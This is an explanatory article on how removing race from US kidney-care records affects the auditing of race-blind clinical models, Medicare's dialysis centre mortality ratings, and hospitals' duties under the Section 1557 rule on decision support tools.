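Comparing a model's errors across racial groups requires knowing each patient's race. Removing race from patients' records, unlike removing it from a formula, therefore takes away a way of checking the formula. In American kidney care, laboratories began switching to the race-blind kidney equation in late 2021, and in July 2025 the federal government dropped race from the form that registers new patients with kidney failure.

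### How to audit a race-blind model

A hospital can audit a race-blind model by running it on past patients whose outcomes it already knows, then using the race in their records to compare predictions with outcomes in each racial group. The model does not use race to make its predictions, and the doctors who rely on it need not see patients' recorded race.

Suppose a race-blind model screens patients for a dangerous infection and misses 20 of the 100 who have it. A hospital with no record of race knows only that the model misses 20% of cases. A hospital that does record race might find that the model missed 6 of 60 infected white patients (10%) and 14 of 40 infected Black patients (35%), which would give it a reason to investigate the difference.

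Researchers used patients' recorded race to find most of the known errors in race-blind tools, including those in the care management software and the 2021 kidney equation. Without those records, critics who say that race-blind models hide inequity could not prove it of any particular model, and supporters of race-aware models would have no race data to enter into them.

### What Medicare stopped asking

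When a doctor decides that a patient needs regular dialysis or a kidney transplant to stay alive, the treating centre files Form CMS-2728 with the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). The form helps establish whether the patient qualifies for Medicare and supplies data to the US Renal Data System, the national registry researchers use to study kidney failure.

In a May 22, 2025 memo, *Non-Substantive Change Request*, Parham (2025) asked the White House budget office to approve a shorter version of a CMS form. A CMS (2025) reference guide lists four deleted questions, which covered race, ethnicity, country of origin or ancestry, and how patients describe themselves. The changes took effect on July 16, 2025. CMS stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several other forms too.

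The official reason was "better alignment" with two executive orders, one on "gender ideology" and one ending government diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Parham gave no reason specific to kidney disease. The memo called the edits non-substantive, a type of change agencies can make without asking for public comment, and estimated that they would not reduce the paperwork burden. But it also said that the government, dialysis centres and researchers use the form's data to monitor the quality and type of care patients receive.

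The change may be easy to reverse. CMS told centres in a notice that it had not altered the database and that batch submissions would be unaffected. The race fields therefore appear to still exist, but it is unclear whether dialysis companies that submit in batches still fill them in.

In their *Request to Reinstate Race and Ethnicity Data Collection*, three kidney organisations asked CMS to restore the questions, with patients reporting their own race. One was the American Nephrology Nurses Association. The other two, the American Society of Nephrology (ASN) and the National Kidney Foundation (NKF), had earlier set up the task force that took race out of the kidney equation. The two positions are consistent, since NKF and ASN objected to using race to calculate a patient's result and now want it recorded to see how patients fare.

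The letter gives examples of what the data had shown. Black Americans are nearly four times as likely as white Americans to develop kidney failure. In 2022, Black and Hispanic patients under 65 were less likely than others to start dialysis at home, join the transplant list or get a transplant, whatever their insurance. Talking Points Memo's *The Trump Admin's War on Data Is Compromising Major Health Advancements* reports that doctors and researchers say decades of these figures helped make possible a 2009 discovery that may partly explain Black Americans' high rate of kidney failure. On December 30, 2025, the research committee of the American Nephrology Nurses Association (ANNA) wrote to CMS again in its *Request to Reinstate Race and Ethnicity Fields on Form CMS‑2728*.

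Some of the monitoring can continue because the transplant network still records candidates' race. Researchers could repeat the study that found more transplants for Black candidates after the backdating. But the network's records cover only people who have reached a transplant centre. To learn how many Black patients with kidney failure never get that far, researchers need a count of everyone whose kidneys have failed. The transplant study's researchers warned that ending the registry's race data put decades of progress at risk, Lapid reported for Reuters.

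At the end of 2025 the dialysis reporting system also dropped the fields in which centres attested to their commitment to health equity and to screening patients for social needs, according to CMS's *Removal of Facility Commitment to Health Equity and Patient Social Drivers*. These attestations described the centres' activities and would not have replaced a patient's race or income in an audit. Without them, though, there is less information about whether centres ask patients about the living conditions that many critics of race correction want doctors to consider.

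The case against recording race is that clerks sometimes guess it, the categories are crude, and somebody can put it back into a formula as long as a hospital holds the data. Self-reporting and the safeguards that the kidney organisations proposed would solve some of these problems. Crude categories limit what an audit can find, but they were good enough to reveal large errors in the kidney equation and the care management software.

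### Better ratings for the same care

Medicare also uses race and ethnicity to rate dialysis centres. It publishes a standardised mortality ratio for each one:

ratio = actual deaths ÷ expected deaths

A model estimates the expected deaths from patient characteristics such as age, other illnesses, race and ethnicity. A ratio of actual to expected deaths above 1 means that more patients died than the model predicted for a similar group nationally. Patients and referring doctors can use the ratings to choose a centre, and centres can use them to decide where to improve.

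A study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, led by Kalli Koukounas Green of Brown University, simulated how removing race and ethnicity would change these ratings. According to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026), the researchers took data on 6,895 centres from 2017 to 2020 and used the same data to calculate each centre's rating with and without race and ethnicity in the model.

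| Centres | Change in rating category when race and ethnicity are left out |
|---|---|
| Highest proportions of Black patients | 27% moved to a better category |
| Most socially disadvantaged patients | Nearly 22% moved to a better category |
| Fewer disadvantaged patients | About 15% moved to a worse category |

Centres that served more disadvantaged patients generally had worse ratings than other centres when the model included race and ethnicity, but that gap nearly disappeared when race and ethnicity were left out. Green said that a patient might choose a centre "not knowing that the more favorable rating is due to a modeling change".

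The study is a simulation on older data, but it shows how much depends on the choice of model. Medicare has not made clear how it will calculate future ratings or when patients will see a difference. The effect would be gradual, because patients who began treatment before July 2025 already have a race on file.

### Why race lowered some centres' ratings

The University of Michigan group that calculates the ratio for Medicare had explained the race adjustment a decade earlier, in *Risk Adjustment and the Assessment of Disparities in Dialysis Mortality Outcomes*. Kalbfleisch, Wolfe and colleagues wrote that Black patients on dialysis tend to live longer than other dialysis patients, unlike in most of medicine. A model that includes race therefore expects fewer deaths at a centre with many Black patients, so the same number of actual deaths produces a higher ratio.

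Suppose that 15% of Black dialysis patients and 20% of others die in a year, and that 40% of all patients are Black, so the national death rate is 18%. A centre has 80 Black patients and 20 others, and 17 of the 100 die. If the patients are otherwise typical, a model that includes race predicts 80 × 0.15 + 20 × 0.20 = 16 deaths, while a race-blind model predicts 18.

| Model | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Ratio |
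|---|---|---|---|
| With race | 16 | 17 | 1.06 |
| Race-blind | 18 | 17 | 0.94 |

The real figures for 2010 were close to these. Kalbfleisch and colleagues ranked 5,920 centres by their share of Black patients. For the tenth with the largest share, the ratio was 0.93 without adjustment for race and 1.06 with it. These centres therefore appeared better than the national average in the race-blind ratings and worse in the adjusted ones.

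The result depends on how the model measures the effect of race. If Black patients are more often treated at centres that provide worse care, a simple national comparison would mix the effect of being Black with the effect of worse care. The model would then predict more deaths among Black patients partly because of their centres, which would make those centres look better than they are. To avoid this, the Michigan group first compared Black patients only with other patients at the same centre, then applied the differences it found to every centre in the country.

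Race adjustment can work in the opposite direction, as in the heart surgeons' ratings, where including race helps hospitals that treat many Black patients.

### Was the adjustment unfair?

On one reading, the race adjustment penalised centres for the patients they served. The top tenth of centres treated people from poorer neighbourhoods, with an average median household income of about $39,000 a year, compared with $50,000 for the other centres. Some of these centres may have had fewer resources, and their patients may have been sicker than their records showed. A poor rating could then send patients and referrals elsewhere without helping the people who remained.

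The adjustment also applies the same survival advantage to every Black patient, although its cause is unknown. Kalbfleisch and colleagues mention genetics, better nutrition and the possibility that Black patients are healthier when they start dialysis. Unequal access to transplants might also contribute, because if fewer healthy Black patients get a new kidney, more of them stay on dialysis and raise average survival among Black dialysis patients. A centre whose Black patients lack the average advantage would have too few expected deaths and an undeservedly bad rating.

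On the other reading, leaving out race hides a real difference in how long patients live. The best evidence for this comes from non-Black patients. When the Michigan group calculated separate ratios for Black and non-Black patients, both groups had more deaths than expected at the centres with the most Black patients, and the excess was larger for non-Black patients. An exaggerated survival advantage for Black patients cannot explain the excess among non-Black patients. In the example above, including race raises a non-Black patient's expected risk from 18% to 20%, which makes the centre's results for those patients look better.

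The adjusted ratings probably identified centres where patients of all races died sooner than similar patients elsewhere, at least in 2010, but they did not show that the staff were at fault. Poverty is an obvious alternative explanation. When the researchers adjusted for the socioeconomic level of patients' ZIP codes, the results for race barely changed, but a ZIP code is a crude measure of how someone lives, so causes outside the centre's control remain possible.

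A regulator could publish each centre's ratio separately for Black patients and for everyone else, and give more money to centres with poor results in poor areas. Both readings would support this, because it neither hides the deaths nor assumes that the centre caused them. But separate ratios require data on patients' race, which the registry is losing fairly quickly. In the 2010 data, 34% of patients had been in treatment for less than a year and another 15% for one to two years. If turnover is similar now, about half of patients will have no race recorded from the form within roughly two years of the change.

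Centres cannot easily make up for this on their own. The 2010 data covered 514,357 patients, an average of 87 per centre. The equity checklist by Siddique and colleagues suggests at least 100 outcomes in each racial group. An average centre has too few patients to reach that number in a year, even if every patient died. Only a national registry or a very large dialysis company has enough patients.

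### What Section 1557 asks of hospitals

Federal law requires health care providers to look for discrimination in their formulas. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in any health programme that receives federal money. In a May 2024 rule, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools". McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains that the term covers any method, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, including paper charts. It excludes tools for scheduling, billing codes and staffing, so the appointment software that gave Black patients longer waits would not be covered.

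The rule sets a general ban on discriminating through such tools and gives providers two continuing duties (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify the tools they use that take race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The ban took effect in July 2024, and providers had until May 1, 2025, to comply with the two duties.

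The duty to identify tools depends on a formula's inputs, not on whether its results differ between groups. A hospital has to look for an old lung equation because the equation uses race. It has no specific duty to look for racial bias in a model that relies on insurance claims and ZIP codes instead, even bias of the kind that Obermeyer's group found. The general ban still applies to that model.

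### Where the rule stands in late 2026

The two duties have survived a court challenge to other parts of the rule. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. The government's list of affected provisions in the Federal Register (2026) does not include the section on decision tools. In June 2026 HHS said it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against race discrimination, but how actively it will do so for clinical tools is less certain. Before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology noted that HHS had removed several online compliance guides and that changing priorities and a major reorganisation had made its intentions unclear.

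A change to the regulations under another law may matter more. In July 2026 HHS ended "disparate-impact liability" under its Title VI regulations, so it no longer treats a practice as illegal under them merely because the practice has worse effects on one racial group. Paula Stannard, the department's civil rights director, said when announcing the change that HHS would not pressure institutions to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The change is limited to Title VI, according to LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers. But Section 1557 borrows its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital might argue that the narrower standard should apply there too.

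A patient can challenge a race-adjusted formula as intentional discrimination because it uses race openly. If only intent counts, a race-blind formula with unequal results will likely be much harder to challenge. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional, but those disparities can't be calculated unless patients' race is recorded.

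### Complying without race data

A provider can meet the two duties without knowing any patient's race. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), a hospital can ask a tool's developer what the inputs are, read medical journals, consult professional associations and review patients' complaints. HHS confirmed in a January 2025 letter that the rule does not prescribe particular steps. As an example of reducing the risk, its civil rights office suggested replacing a race-adjusted eGFR equation with the 2021 version.

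That would be a reasonable way to comply, and it takes little more than a change to the laboratory's software. But the hospital would not learn from it that the new equation also has errors, which run in opposite directions for Black patients and everyone else. The hospital might learn this from a journal, if researchers elsewhere had recorded race. Complaints are a poor substitute for that research, since a patient cannot see the error in her own result.

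The July 2025 change affects federal forms and does not stop hospitals from asking patients their race and recording the answer, so a large hospital system can still audit its own tools. Smaller hospitals would have to agree on how to record race and pool their records to have enough patients in each group to test.
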